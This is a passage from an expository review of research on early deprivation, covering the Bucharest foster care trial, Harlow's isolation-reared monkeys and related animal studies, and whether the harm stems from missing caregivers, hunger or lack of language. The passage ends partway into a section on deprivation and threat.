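Before random assignment, the researchers observed the children in institutions with a member of staff, using the strange situation procedure. They chose the caregiver the institution said the child liked best, or someone who knew the child well if the child had no favourite. Fox, Nelson and Zeanah (2017) report in *The Effects of Psychosocial Deprivation on Attachment* that coders also rated how fully each child had formed an attachment. Every child in the comparison families showed a fully formed attachment, but only 3% of the children in institutions did. Ainsworth had said that an attachment might not form in extraordinary circumstances, and life in these institutions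 apparently qualified.

At 42 months, 49.2% of the foster care group were securely attached, compared with 17.5% of the care-as-usual group. The foster children's rate was close to the average in the large meta-analysis of strange situation studies, though coders use different rules for preschoolers. Evidently, children who have no proper attachment at almost two years old can still form a secure one.

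McLaughlin, Zeanah and colleagues, in *Attachment security as a mechanism* (2012), examined whether this improvement protected the children's mental health. They reported results separately for girls and boys:

| Outcome | Girls, foster care | Girls, care as usual | Boys, foster care | Boys, care as usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure attachment at 42 months | 63% | 12% | 35% | 21% |
| Anxiety or depressive disorder at 54 months | 13% | 48% | 30% | 48% |

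Foster care significantly reduced these disorders in girls but not in boys. The counts are so small, though, that the difference between the two effects could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2, calculated simply from the published counts). The evidence for a sex difference in secure attachment is somewhat stronger (p ≈ 0.04), but boys in foster care scored significantly higher than the other boys when coders rated security on a nine-point scale.

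McLaughlin and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that secure attachment fully explained the girls' better mental health. When they took account of whether each girl was securely attached, the estimated effect of foster care on disorders shrank by only about 10%. When they used the nine-point scale instead, it shrank by 41% and was no longer statistically significant, but in a small sample an effect can lose significance without disappearing. As with response to distress, the researchers could not assign attachment at random.

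These results also make the callousness finding harder to explain. Girls gained more in security, but only boys showed a clear drop in callousness. If concern for others came mainly from secure attachment, we would expect callousness to fall more in girls. Girls usually score lower on callousness, so they may have had less room to improve. Fox and colleagues report, however, that security helped explain the lower callousness of boys whose caregivers responded to their distress.

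### Attachment disorders

Attachment disorders are rarer and more extreme than insecure attachment. *Attachment Goes to Court* describes reactive attachment disorder, in which a child doesn't turn to any caregiver when alarmed, and disinhibited social engagement disorder, which was common among the Romanian adoptees in Britain.

At 12, the foster care group showed fewer signs of both disorders than the care-as-usual group. According to *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, the withdrawn behaviour had improved faster than the disinhibited behaviour. When the children were four and a half, the researchers had also tested whether they would go with a stranger who came to the door. Children in the care-as-usual group did so more often than children who had never lived in an institution, and the foster children were in between.

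Perhaps a withdrawn child only needs to find somebody worth turning to, while a disinhibited child has a habit to unlearn.

### Effects up to age 18

King and colleagues combined 7,088 scores from assessments between the ages of 30 months and 18 years. They expressed each difference between the groups in standard deviations to compare measures as different as height and anxiety. In this table, a positive number means the foster care group did better.

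| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive attachment disorder | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Disinhibited social engagement | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| Aggression and other conduct problems | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Brain activity (alpha waves) | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
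| Attention problems and overactivity | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 |

The average benefit was about a quarter of a standard deviation for psychiatric symptoms, and about the same for the other outcomes combined. It was already present at 30 months and hardly faded. Foster care helped most with relationships and IQ, although its designers had not set out to raise IQ.

King and colleagues left out callousness because they chose outcomes that the project had measured consistently since early childhood. Conduct problems, the closest outcome in the table to a moral one, followed an unusual course. Foster care made almost no difference to them in early childhood, but by adolescence the foster care group had significantly fewer. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* also found that foster care reduced irritability at 16.

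Humphreys, Miron and colleagues used a measure that comes closer to values, in which caregivers rated the 12-year-olds' prosocial behaviour on eight items. They counted a child as doing adequately if the score was no more than one standard deviation below the average for children who had never lived in an institution. In the foster care group, 70% met this standard, compared with 46% of the care-as-usual group and 84% of the children who had never lived in an institution.

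This was one of seven areas of life the study covered, and the difference (p ≈ 0.015) would not be significant after a strict correction for testing all seven. The caregivers also knew where the children had lived, and King and colleagues acknowledge that foster parents may describe children more favourably than institutional staff. Still, the result is in the same direction as the callousness finding and includes both sexes. Overall, 56% of the foster care group did adequately in at least six of the seven areas, compared with 23% of the care-as-usual group, and the benefit did not differ significantly between boys and girls.

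*Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Megan Hare and colleagues followed 93 of the original 136 children to an average age of almost 19. They assessed adaptive functioning, the practical skills a person needs to live independently. According to *Effects of Early Adversity Last Into Young Adulthood*, a conference programme from the Society for Research in Child Development, they used the Vineland scales, which cover communication, socialization and daily living.

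The foster care group had the skills of an average person aged 15.2, and the care-as-usual group those of someone aged 12.5. This difference, which was in skills rather than values, was clearest in communication and socialization. Both groups were well behind the young adults who had never lived in an institution. The quality of care at ages 12 and 16 helped explain the foster care group's advantage, so part of the benefit may have come from better care as teenagers.

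### Whether earlier placement helped

Children in the foster care group were between almost seven and 33 months old at placement. Those who moved earlier did better on several measures. Children who joined a family before 24 months were more likely to be securely attached at 42 months. Teachers rated the social skills of eight-year-olds who had been placed before 20 months as highly as those of children who had always lived in families. Children placed earlier also had higher IQs, but age at placement had no clear link to physical growth.

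The advantage of earlier placement mostly faded with age. In King and colleagues' analysis, children placed earlier had fewer psychiatric symptoms in early childhood, but not at eight or 16. By 16, earlier placement was also no longer significantly associated with the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity. By then, it mattered more whether the teenagers still lived with their original foster family. Those who did had fewer symptoms and better cognitive and physical outcomes, perhaps because losing a family is harmful, or because families found it harder to keep a teenager who was already struggling.

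One effect that did last to age 12 shows how fragile these results can be. Humphreys, Miron and colleagues found that 11 of the 14 children placed by 20 months were doing well overall, compared with 16 of the 35 placed later. If one more of the 14 had not been doing well, the difference would not have been statistically significant. It was also not significant when the researchers divided the children at 24 months instead of 20.

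The age at which children entered foster care was not random. It depended mainly on how old they were when the trial began, so those who moved later had also spent longer in an institution. The study of Romanian adoptees in Britain has the same problem, and the Bucharest trial cannot test the six-month threshold reported in that study because none of the foster children left an institution that early.

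### The ethical debate

Researchers already had decades of evidence that institutions were bad for young children, which made it hard to justify leaving half the children in the trial there. The children were also too young to consent, and the state had custody of them.

The project's leaders replied that they had made nobody worse off. Without the trial, none of the 68 children would have gone to these foster families, and no child stayed in an institution just because of the study. The authorities could move any child at any time, and when the trial ended at 54 months, the Romanian government took over support of the foster families. Several ethics committees in Romania and the United States had approved the plan. In 2009, the bioethicist Franklin Miller treated the trial as a demonstration project, which can be worthwhile if it persuades officials to adopt something researchers already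 expect to work.

This defence is strongest if the researchers could not have found good homes for all 136 children. Otherwise, they would have needed to argue that the knowledge justified the harm to the children who stayed in institutions.

### The first two years

Every child in the trial started life in an institution or entered one early, typically at two or three months. The trial randomized only which children moved to foster care, so it can't measure the effects of that early time in an institution.

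The only evidence on this comes from comparing the trial children with children who had always lived in families. At 12, the average IQ was 98 among children who had never lived in an institution, 79 in the foster care group and 70 in the care-as-usual group. Early deprivation may have caused much of the 19-point gap that remained after foster care. But the groups probably differed from birth. The trial children weighed only about 2.8 kilograms at birth on average, and little is known about their parents' health. Genes also contribute to callousness, so institutional care may not fully explain why the trial children scored higher on it.

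The trial doesn't show which part of family life helped. A child who moved to a foster home gained a steady caregiver, but also toys, conversation, a neighbourhood and perhaps siblings. The filmed observations suggest that caregivers' response to children's distress was important, but only a trial that varied that response alone could confirm it.

If concern for others depends on early care, the foster boys' lower callousness suggests that providing that care at about age two is not too late. But staff had already fed and washed the boys before then, and most of the children in the institutions had a favorite caregiver, so the trial can't show how a child with no one to care for them would have developed.

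## Animal experiments: rearing in isolation and by another species

Children in even the worst orphanages had somebody to feed them, and most lived among other children. The American psychologist Harry Harlow raised infant rhesus monkeys in complete isolation, while keeping them warm and fed. Rhesus monkeys normally grow up in troops, where they cling to their mothers at first and later spend much of the day playing with other young monkeys.

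*Total social isolation in monkeys* (Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow, 1965) describes the best-known of these experiments. According to Knowt's *Total Social Isolation in Monkeys Study Notes*, each infant went into a steel chamber within hours of birth and stayed there for three, six or 12 months without contact with any animal or person. The light was always on, and white noise masked most sounds from outside.

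### How isolated monkeys behaved

*Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates* (McKinney, Suomi and Harlow, 1975) reports that three months of isolation disturbed monkeys only temporarily. Monkeys isolated for six to twelve months hardly explored, groomed or played when they came out, and spent most of their time rocking, huddling and clasping themselves.

*Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes an experiment in which pairs of monkeys reared in isolation for six months met pairs of normal monkeys of the same age every day for eight months. The normal monkeys often attacked the isolated ones without provocation. The isolated monkeys never learned to play with the normal monkeys, but from about the fifth month they played clumsily with each other. Monkeys isolated for a year didn't improve even that much.

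Aggression became a problem later. At about three years old, monkeys isolated for six months feared unfamiliar monkeys but also attacked them. Those isolated for twelve months made threats but did not attack, and showed almost no friendly behaviour. McKinney and colleagues report that adult isolates would attack a newborn, which normal monkeys rarely do, or a dominant male, which is dangerous. The isolates could evidently fight but hadn't learned which monkeys to leave alone.

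Females reared in isolation would not mate as adults, so the researchers forcibly impregnated several of them. Most ignored or abused their first baby, and several killed it. The surviving babies kept trying to cling, and some mothers gradually let them. From the fourth month, these mothers punished their babies less than normal mothers did and let them nurse more. They also looked after their later babies adequately or well, whereas most mothers who had rejected their first baby for six months mistreated later ones too.

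Harlow and Suomi thought the persistent babies had acted as therapists for their mothers. But the mothers who gave in may have been less damaged to begin with, which would also explain why they did better with their next babies. Even these mothers behaved abnormally towards males.

### Other young monkeys instead of a mother

Harlow is most famous for showing that infant monkeys want more from a mother than food. He gave them two dummy mothers, a wire one that supplied food and a terry cloth one that didn't. The infants spent far more time on the cloth one, as *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* describes.

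A cloth dummy can comfort an infant monkey but can't teach it to behave like other monkeys. In another experiment, four monkeys that had spent six months in isolation lived with heated cloth dummies for two weeks and then in pairs. They soon began to play, but their play was clumsy and hardly improved over the next six months.

Monkeys raised with other infants but no mother do much better than monkeys raised in isolation. McKinney and colleagues say that all the rearing methods used in laboratories except isolation can produce socially normal rhesus monkeys. Scientific American's *Social Deprivation in Monkeys* suggested that peers might matter more than mothers. This fits the behaviour of the Terezín children, who had each other but no parents.

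*Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity* (Conti, Hansman and colleagues, 2012) analysed the health records of 231 rhesus monkeys that researchers had randomly assigned at birth to a mother, to a group of peers, or to a dummy mother with some time among peers. Those without real mothers had worse long-term health, and a normal social life later didn't make up for it. So a mother may be unnecessary for learning to get along with other monkeys but still important in other ways.

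### Recovery with younger monkeys

Harlow and his colleague Stephen Suomi suspected that normal monkeys of the same age were poor companions for isolates because they attacked them. They therefore tried younger monkeys, which would cling to an isolate instead of fighting it and would learn to play alongside it.

The isolates were four males that had spent their first six months alone. The "therapists" were four normal females aged three months. None of the therapists had grown up with a mother. They had lived in a nursery and then with dummy mothers, but had spent two hours a day with other infants, which was apparently enough to make them suitable companions.

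At first, each isolate spent two hours in a cage with one therapist, three days a week. Later, isolates and therapists met in groups of four in a playroom. The isolates huddled in a corner, and the therapists came over and clung to them. Within a week of the first cage sessions, the isolates were clinging back, and within two weeks they were playing. By the age of one, they explored and played almost as much as the therapists, and most of their rocking and huddling had stopped. Suomi and Harlow published a fuller account in 1972.

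The isolates also came to play like males. Young male rhesus monkeys wrestle and pretend to bite, while females mostly chase each other. The therapists played only female games, but by the end the isolates mostly wrestled. They can't have learned this by copying the therapists. The isolates seem to have needed friendly company in order to play, but they developed the male style of play without a model. The therapists began to clasp themselves slightly more, perhaps copying the isolates.

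Harlow and Suomi don't describe testing any untreated isolates alongside these four monkeys, but earlier isolates had never recovered nearly so well. A greater limitation is that the monkeys were only a year old when the experiment ended, so their recovery in play doesn't show that they would later mate normally or care for their young.

### Was there a critical period?

The four isolates in the therapist experiment recovered after six months alone, and McKinney and colleagues concluded that there was no rigid critical period. Researchers had previously considered the effects of long isolation permanent. University of Oregon's *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments* reports that they had concluded monkeys could recover only if they spent less than 90 days without a mother, half as long as the four isolates spent alone. They estimated that the limit for human babies was about six months,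 which happens to match the point at which problems became much more common among the Romanian adoptees in Britain.

In 1975 Melinda Novak and Harlow reported that even monkeys isolated for a full year could recover with younger companions, if they first had time to get used to their new surroundings. Other researchers housed a 12-year-old female isolate with an infant for 20 weeks. She became 24 times as likely to behave socially, but slapped and bit herself as much as before. Her case suggests that some effects of isolation, though perhaps not all, can lessen in adulthood.

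Results from drug treatment support the same conclusion. McKinney and colleagues gave the antipsychotic chlorpromazine to four monkeys that had spent their first year in partial isolation and had also suffered other traumatic treatment. Within two months the monkeys huddled less, and some began to play. A drug can't teach a monkey to play, so fear may have been suppressing abilities they already had.

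None of this rules out a sensitive period. Isolation did more harm when it began at birth than when it began later, a comparison that wasn't possible in the orphanage studies. But monkeys isolated later had already had some company, which may have protected them. Isolation itself may also have kept the sensitive period open, as darkness does for a kitten's vision.

### Barren chambers and cruelty

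The isolated monkeys also had very little to look at or do. One theory was that the shock of moving from a dull chamber to a busy playroom caused their problems. Researchers tested this by letting some monkeys get used to the playroom during their isolation, but these monkeys behaved about as badly as the others.

Confinement could do great harm, though. Harlow also built a "vertical chamber", a narrow steel trough with sloping sides. Four infants spent six weeks in these chambers and came out at three months old. Eight months later, they showed almost no social behaviour, even though they had regularly spent time with other monkeys. Three months in an ordinary isolation chamber had caused only brief problems. Infants in both kinds of chamber lacked company, so something else about the vertical chamber must have caused the greater harm, perhaps the lack of room to move.

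The monkeys suffered severely. Rise for Animals, an advocacy group, says that one stopped eating after its release and died, and that the experiments proved only the obvious, that isolation hurts social animals. The harm was predictable, but the recovery surprised even the researchers. The American Anti-Vivisection Society's *Maternal Deprivation Report* criticised the use of animals as models in such research. A related objection is that the experiments are informative only if monkeys have feelings much like ours, and the closer the likeness, the harder it is to justify isolating them. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* says that ethics rules would most likely forbid the most extreme methods now.

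### Rhesus monkeys among a gentler species

A much kinder experiment than rearing in isolation housed young rhesus monkeys with stumptail macaques, a related species. Rhesus monkeys seldom make up after a fight, but stumptails often do, typically with one monkey presenting its rear and the other clasping its haunches. De Waal and Ren (1988) report in *Comparison of the reconciliation behavior of stumptail and rhesus macaques* that stumptails make up about as readily with distant acquaintances as with close companions.

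de Waal and Johanowicz (1993), in *Modification of Reconciliation Behavior Through Social Experience*, housed juvenile rhesus monkeys with juvenile stumptails for five months. A control group of rhesus monkeys of the same ages and sexes went through the same procedure without any stumptails. Among the rhesus monkeys that lived with stumptails, the proportion of fights that ended in reconciliation gradually rose to about three times the usual level. It stayed high after the stumptails had gone and the rhesus monkeys had only each other for company.

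The rhesus monkeys groomed each other less over time, so they hadn't become friendlier in every way. De Waal and Johanowicz suggest that living with a species that is more relaxed about rank changed the monkeys' general attitude to others. Alternatively, the monkeys may have learned that approaching an opponent is safe, and this could have remained true once they were all doing it. Either way, they formed a habit during five months with the other species and kept it after the two were separated. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit would last into adulthood, or in a troop of rhesus monkeys that didn't share it.

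Animals may pick up such habits partly because they want to be like those around them. *In Tune with Others* (de Waal and Bonnie, 2009) describes an experiment in which 13 capuchin monkeys watched a companion open one of three boxes and then chose a box themselves. When all the boxes were empty, they still picked the same box as the companion 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When only the companion found food, they copied friends more often than rivals (59% and 45%). The other two conditions showed no such difference, so the evidence that friendship matters is weak.

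### Wolves and chimpanzees in human company

Some researchers have instead given the same upbringing to species with different drives. In Budapest, people raised wolf pups individually in their homes, and others raised dog pups the same way. At 16 weeks, researchers tested both in a version of the strange situation procedure. The dogs responded differently to the person who had raised them than to a stranger, but the wolves didn't, according to *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity*. The researchers suggested that, during domestication, dogs had evolved the ability to become attached to people.

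Later studies disagree. Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation*, raised wolves and dogs under identical conditions and found that at 23 weeks the wolves, like the dogs, distinguished a familiar person from a stranger. Gácsi and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on “Human‐directed attachment behaviour in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation for human‐dog attachment bonds”*, objected that preferring a familiar person isn't the same as being attached to them, and pointed out that several people had shared the pups' care. Hansen Wheat and colleagues replied, in *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions*, that the familiar person had spent more time with the pups than anyone else, and that the wolves became less stressed when she returned.

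Adult wolves may form such bonds too. In *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*, Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues (2020) found that hand-reared wolves were more distressed when their handler left than when a stranger did. So attachment is probably not the clearest difference between dogs and wolves. In 2003 Ádám Miklósi and colleagues gave dogs and hand-raised wolves a problem they couldn't solve, and the dogs looked back at their human companion sooner and for longer. The wolves were less inclined to turn to people for help, even though they had also grown up with them.

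In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald, treating the two as similarly as they could. Gua at first followed spoken requests better than Donald, but she never learned to speak. Donald began to imitate her food bark. Another couple raised a chimpanzee called Viki from infancy in the 1940s and 1950s. After years of training, she could say about four words, hoarsely.

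Growing up in a human home did affect whom these apes identified with and copied. When Viki sorted photographs of people and animals, she put her own picture with the people. De Waal and Bonnie note that apes raised by humans are good at copying humans, while apes raised by apes copy other apes. But the people who raised Gua and Viki were mainly interested in language and intelligence, as Itard was with Victor, so they left little evidence about fairness or concern for others.

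Chimpanzees in human homes also lose the company of other chimpanzees. *Stereotypical Behaviors in Chimpanzees Rescued from the African Bushmeat and Pet Trade* describes two orphans, Poco and Safari, who still behaved abnormally many years after joining other chimpanzees in a sanctuary. Farooqi and Koyama cite a study in which play turned into fighting more often among orphaned chimpanzees than among those raised by their mothers. Some apparent limits of chimpanzee nature could therefore be damage from an upbringing that suited a human child but not a chimpanzee.

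### Drives and company compared

| Comparison | Drives | Company | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated and normal rhesus monkeys | Same | None or ordinary | Isolates hardly played, mated or cared for their young |
| Rhesus monkeys with and without stumptails | Same | Gentler species or own species | Those with stumptails made up after three times the proportion of fights |
| Hand-raised wolves and dogs | Different | Same | Dogs looked to people for help more |
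| Gua and Donald | Different | Nearly the same | Only Donald learned to speak |

Neither drives nor upbringing was enough alone. The isolated monkeys had the drives of any rhesus monkey but couldn't live normally with others, and Gua had much the same upbringing as Donald but did not become like a human child. The stumptail experiment suggests that the two work together. Rhesus monkeys already reconcile occasionally, and living with stumptails affected how often they did it. Nobody has shown that company could give them a kind of social behaviour for which they had no inborn basis.

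These findings are only distantly related to human values. A rhesus monkey that makes up after a fight may only want to avoid another one, and a monkey reared in isolation that attacks a newborn may be frightened rather than callous. Jules Masserman and his colleagues came closer to measuring concern in 1964, when they found that most of the rhesus monkeys they tested would go hungry rather than pull a chain that gave another monkey an electric shock. Giving monkeys reared in isolation the same choice, before and after their time with younger monkeys, would have been a better test of whether caring about others depends on early company.

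## Is it missing social contact or general damage?

Harlow kept his isolated monkeys warm and well fed, so hunger and cold can't explain why they rocked and huddled. But the children in Romania's orphanages lacked almost everything. *Children in Institutional Care* (van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "structural neglect" for the mixture of poor physical conditions, unstable staffing and inadequate contact with caregivers often found in institutions. If a boy from such a place grows up unable to keep friends, the cause could be any of these, his genes, or his mother's health during pregnancy.

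If hunger caused most of the harm, orphanages provide little evidence about how upbringing affects values, because hunger would also have harmed a child with devoted parents. But if most of the harm came from the lack of familiar adults, concern for others may well depend on growing up with such adults.

### What each cause predicts

The possible causes lead to different predictions:

- If poor food was the cause, underweight children should have done worse than better-fed children from the same orphanages. Children who go hungry at home should also develop similar problems.
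- If children had too little to do, toys and activities should prevent the harm, and language and intelligence should suffer most.
- If untreated illness was the cause, orphanages with good doctors should not produce the same problems.
- If violence or fear was the cause, the children should be jumpy and suspicious, which is hard to square with going off happily with strangers.
- If the children differed before birth, those with similar parents who went straight to foster families should have the same problems.
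- If they lacked steady caregivers, problems with relationships should appear even where food, toys and medicine were good, and better caregiving alone should reduce them.

Several causes could also have worked together. A badly fed baby is often listless, and an overworked nurse can easily ignore a listless baby.

### Hunger among the Romanian adoptees

In 2008 Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues on the English and Romanian Adoptees team compared children who had been very underweight when they reached Britain with children who had not. Even among those who had not been underweight, long deprivation was associated with smaller heads, lower IQ and more mental health problems. Head size in childhood is a rough guide to brain size, so something besides a shortage of calories had apparently limited the children's brain growth.

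Later brain scans support the same conclusion. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* reports that adoptees who had spent longer in institutions had smaller brains as adults. The link remained after the researchers allowed for height, birth weight, weight at adoption and a genetic score that predicts the size of the space inside the skull.

The scans don't rule out an effect of diet on brain volume. The link between weight at adoption and brain volume narrowly missed statistical significance (β = 0.19, p = 0.06), but it was about as strong as the height-adjusted link between time in an institution and brain volume (β = −0.20, p = 0.03). Nobody measured what the children had eaten, and a baby of normal weight can still be short of iron or protein.

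Weight is also an imperfect measure of how well a child was fed, because poor care can itself slow growth. *Emotional Deprivation in Children* describes 65 children adopted within Romania, mainly from orphanages. They were short for their age but not thin for their length, and had lost about one month of growth for every three months in an institution. Long periods of poor feeding can also leave children short without making them thin, so these measurements don't prove the review's conclusion that food alone can't have been responsible. But if poor care did slow growth, adjusting for weight removes some of the effect of care along with the effect of food. The adoptee studies would then understate how much care mattered.

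Harm before birth is harder to exclude. According to Sonuga-Barke and colleagues, 33% of the long-deprived adoptees weighed less than 2.5 kilograms at birth, compared with 22% of the Romanian adoptees with short stays and 12% of the UK adoptees. Some of the differences between Romanian and British adoptees may therefore have begun in the womb, so comparing the two Romanian groups is fairer.

### Good nurseries with too many nurses

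Romanian orphanages were so bad that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one hardship. The English residential nurseries that the psychologist Barbara Tizard studied were much better. *Adoption: A Second Chance* (Tizard, 1977) followed children who had entered the nurseries before the age of four months and stayed until they were at least two. The buildings were good, staff were plentiful, and the nurseries tried to keep the children stimulated. But the nurses often moved between groups, and most nurseries discouraged close relationships with particular children. According to Tizard's figures, cited in *Does the type of care matter?* (Roy, 2004), an average of 24 different nurses worked with each child for at least a week in the first year, and 50 had done so by the age of four and a half.

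Thirty of the children were later adopted, 23 returned to their original families and eight went into long-term foster care. At four and a half, the children adopted early had an average IQ of 115, and those who had returned to their families averaged 100. Both groups were friendly with every adult they met. At eight, the adopted children still approached strangers too readily, and half of the children in the two groups sought more attention from teachers and strangers. They also got on better with siblings and younger children than with children of their own age, whereas London children who had always lived at home tended to have friends of their own age and quarrel with their siblings.

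The adopted children could nevertheless form close relationships. About 80% of adoptive parents said they and the child were attached to each other, compared with seven of the 13 parents whose children had come back to them. Tizard thought the adoptive parents had more time for the children and recognised their needs better.

When Tizard and Jill Hodges saw the children again at 16, the adopted teenagers were about as close to their parents as other teenagers were. Teenagers who had returned to their original families were often less close, and they were the group that tended to behave antisocially. But both groups were less likely than other teenagers to have a special friend or to confide in people their own age.

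Because the friendship problems appeared in both kinds of home, they probably began in the nurseries. Antisocial behaviour seems to have depended more on where the children went next. This second conclusion is less certain because nobody assigned the children to families at random. The families who took their children back often had severe difficulties, and the children may have inherited some of the traits behind them.

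Tizard also wondered why children from the nurseries had trouble with peers when the Terezín orphans and the Czech twins had been so loyal to each other. Perhaps the nurses had encouraged the nursery children to turn to adults instead of one another. If so, the problem was partly learned, and another nursery whose staff changed just as often might not have produced it.

### Similar families, different care

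Roy tested whether such problems come from the children's family backgrounds. She compared 19 primary school children in institutional care with 19 of the same age and sex in foster care. The children in both groups had left their parents before their first birthday, and the two sets of parents had similar problems.

The children in institutions were considerably more inattentive and overactive than the foster children, and their cognitive abilities didn't explain the difference. About a third of the institutional group, all boys, were also markedly unselective in their relationships. None of the foster children showed this combination. If the parents' genes or drinking had caused it, some of the foster children should have shown it too.

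But a third of 19 is only about six boys, and social workers may have sent the easier babies to foster families. The children were also still living in institutions when Roy studied them, so their behaviour could have been a response to living there.

### Changing the caregivers in St Petersburg

Researchers from Russia and the United States tried improving the caregiving in St Petersburg's "baby homes", orphanages for children up to about four, while leaving most other conditions unchanged. *Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development* says that the homes already met American standards for medicine, nutrition, safety, hygiene, toys and even the number of staff per child. But the homes lacked stable caregivers who responded to the children.

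The researchers trained caregivers in one home to be warmer and to follow the child's lead. They also reorganised that home so that each child lived in a more family-like group and could get to know particular caregivers. A second home received only the training, and a third carried on as before.

*I. Theoretical, Empirical, and Practical Rationale*, the opening chapter of the team's report, describes substantial gains in physical, mental and social-emotional development in the home that received both changes. Children with and without disabilities improved, and for many outcomes, children who had spent longer in the programme gained more. *Early caregiver-child interaction and children's development* confirms that the project did not change nutrition, medical care, sanitation or safety.

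According to *Case report*, a similar project in Kazakhstan also improved children's growth, especially among those who entered the improved wards in their first year. So better care can improve children's growth without a deliberate change in their food. The children may have eaten more because a familiar person fed them patiently, in which case care and nutrition are less separate than they appear in the list of causes.

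The St Petersburg team studied only three homes and did not assign children to them at random, so other differences between the homes could have contributed. The project also does not show which part of good caregiving helped. A caregiver who responds to a baby also talks and plays with it more, and the programme aimed to increase stimulation as well as affection. *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children* reviews similar programmes and finds that training caregivers can improve several areas of development, though one of the programmes also improved the menu, hygiene and medical visits.

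Poor food and poor care together may do harm sooner than poor care alone. *Research, Practice, and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children* distinguishes "globally depriving" institutions, such as the Romanian orphanages, from "psychosocially depriving" ones, such as the homes in St Petersburg. *Early caregiver-child interaction and children's development* reports more behavioural problems in children who were adopted at 18 months or older from institutions where caregivers rarely interacted with them. Among the Romanian adoptees, the threshold was six months. But researchers used different measures and age groups, so the two thresholds are only roughly comparable.

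### Hunger without an orphanage

Hunger can also harm children who live with their parents. In the winter of 1944–45, a German blockade cut food supplies to the cities of the western Netherlands, and official rations fell below 1,000 calories a day. In 1999 Richard Neugebauer, Hans Hoek and Ezra Susser published an analysis of the army medical records of about 100,000 Dutch men examined at 18. Men whose mothers went through severe famine in the first or second trimester of pregnancy had about 2.5 times the odds of a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder, which involves persistently deceiving, exploiting or harming others. Men exposed only in the last trimester had no clear increase.

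This is the best evidence that lack of food can affect something close to values, because the famine began and ended abruptly and most of the men had grown up in families. However, their mothers also suffered cold, fear and grief, and the diagnosis came from a military examination. The disorder was rare even among men exposed to the famine. An earlier study of Dutch conscripts found no effect of prenatal famine on intelligence test scores, so the hunger does not seem to have caused general brain damage.

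*Effects of early nutrition on neurological and mental competence in human beings* warns that the results of such studies depend on when the hunger occurred, how long and severe it was, which nutrients were missing and what researchers measured. Many Romanian orphans were hungry for months or years after birth, so the Dutch result may not apply to them.

In Mauritius, Jianghong Liu, Adrian Raine and colleagues (2004) found that children with signs of malnutrition at three were more aggressive or overactive at eight and had more conduct problems at 17. The link remained after they allowed for poverty and other family difficulties, but lower IQ helped explain the behaviour at eight and 11.

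In Barbados, Janina Galler and colleagues followed children who had been severely malnourished in their first year but well fed afterwards. The children had far more attention problems at school than their classmates did. At 40 they described themselves as less warm and cooperative, and more mistrustful, than the comparison group did. The malnourished children's homes had also been poorer on average, and their mothers more often depressed, so these differences may not be due to malnutrition alone.

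Given these studies, we can't assume that missing caregivers cause all the inattention or misconduct seen in deprived children. However, none of the studies was designed to test for indiscriminate friendliness, and children in the London nurseries developed it even though they had enough to eat.

### Loved and fed, but short of language

Orphanage children also heard little conversation. Researchers can study the effect of this separately in deaf children with hearing parents, because most of these children have food, safety and affection, but many of their parents don't sign fluently. A deaf child may know that her mother is upset but have no way to find out why.

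Psychologists often test children's understanding of other minds with a story in which a girl puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the marble to a box. The children are asked where she will look for it when she returns. Most hearing children correctly answer "the basket" by about five. In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported that about two thirds of the 26 signing deaf children they tested, aged eight to 13, got such a question wrong. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) found that deaf children whose deaf parents had signed to them from birth did as well as hearing children, so deafness itself was not the problem.

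The delay can last into adulthood and then shrink, as it did among signers in Nicaragua. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested adults who had helped create the first, simple version of the country's sign language. These adults understood false beliefs less well than younger signers who had learned a richer version. Two years later, after learning more signs for thinking and knowing, the older signers did much better.

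Failing to understand what someone believes is different from not caring about them. Anouk Netten and colleagues (2015) found that deaf and hard-of-hearing children aged 9 to 16 reacted to other people's feelings about as strongly as hearing children did, but understood those feelings less well and were less inclined to help. Their poorer understanding could explain the difference in helping.

Some of the social difficulties of children raised in orphanages may likewise come from a lack of conversation. But that doesn't explain all of them, because many of the Romanian adoptees still had trouble after 20 years in families who talked to them.

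| Study | What was missing | What was intact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian adoptees not underweight on arrival | Individual care, stimulation | Enough food to maintain weight | Smaller heads, lower IQ and more problems after long stays |
| London nurseries | Steady caregivers | Food, toys, plentiful staff | Normal IQ, over-friendliness, trouble with peers |
| Roy's institutional group | Steady caregivers | Adequate physical care | Inattention, and unselective relationships in about a third |
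| St Petersburg homes before the programme | Stable, responsive caregivers | Food, medicine, toys, safety | Delays that better caregiving reduced |
| Dutch famine | Food before birth | Family life for most | More antisocial personality disorder, normal intelligence |
| Mauritius and Barbados | Food in early childhood | Life with their families | More inattention or conduct problems |
| Deaf children of hearing parents | Fluent language | Food and affection | Late understanding of other minds |

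### Deprivation and threat

In 2014 the psychologists Katie McLaughlin and Margaret Sheridan proposed that researchers measure two underlying dimensions of early hardship, deprivation and threat, instead of comparing labels such as "poverty" and "abuse" or counting how many bad things had happened to a child. Deprivation is the absence of input that a developing brain normally receives, such as conversation and varied things to do. Threat is harm or the danger of harm, such as a beating or seeing one parent attack the other.

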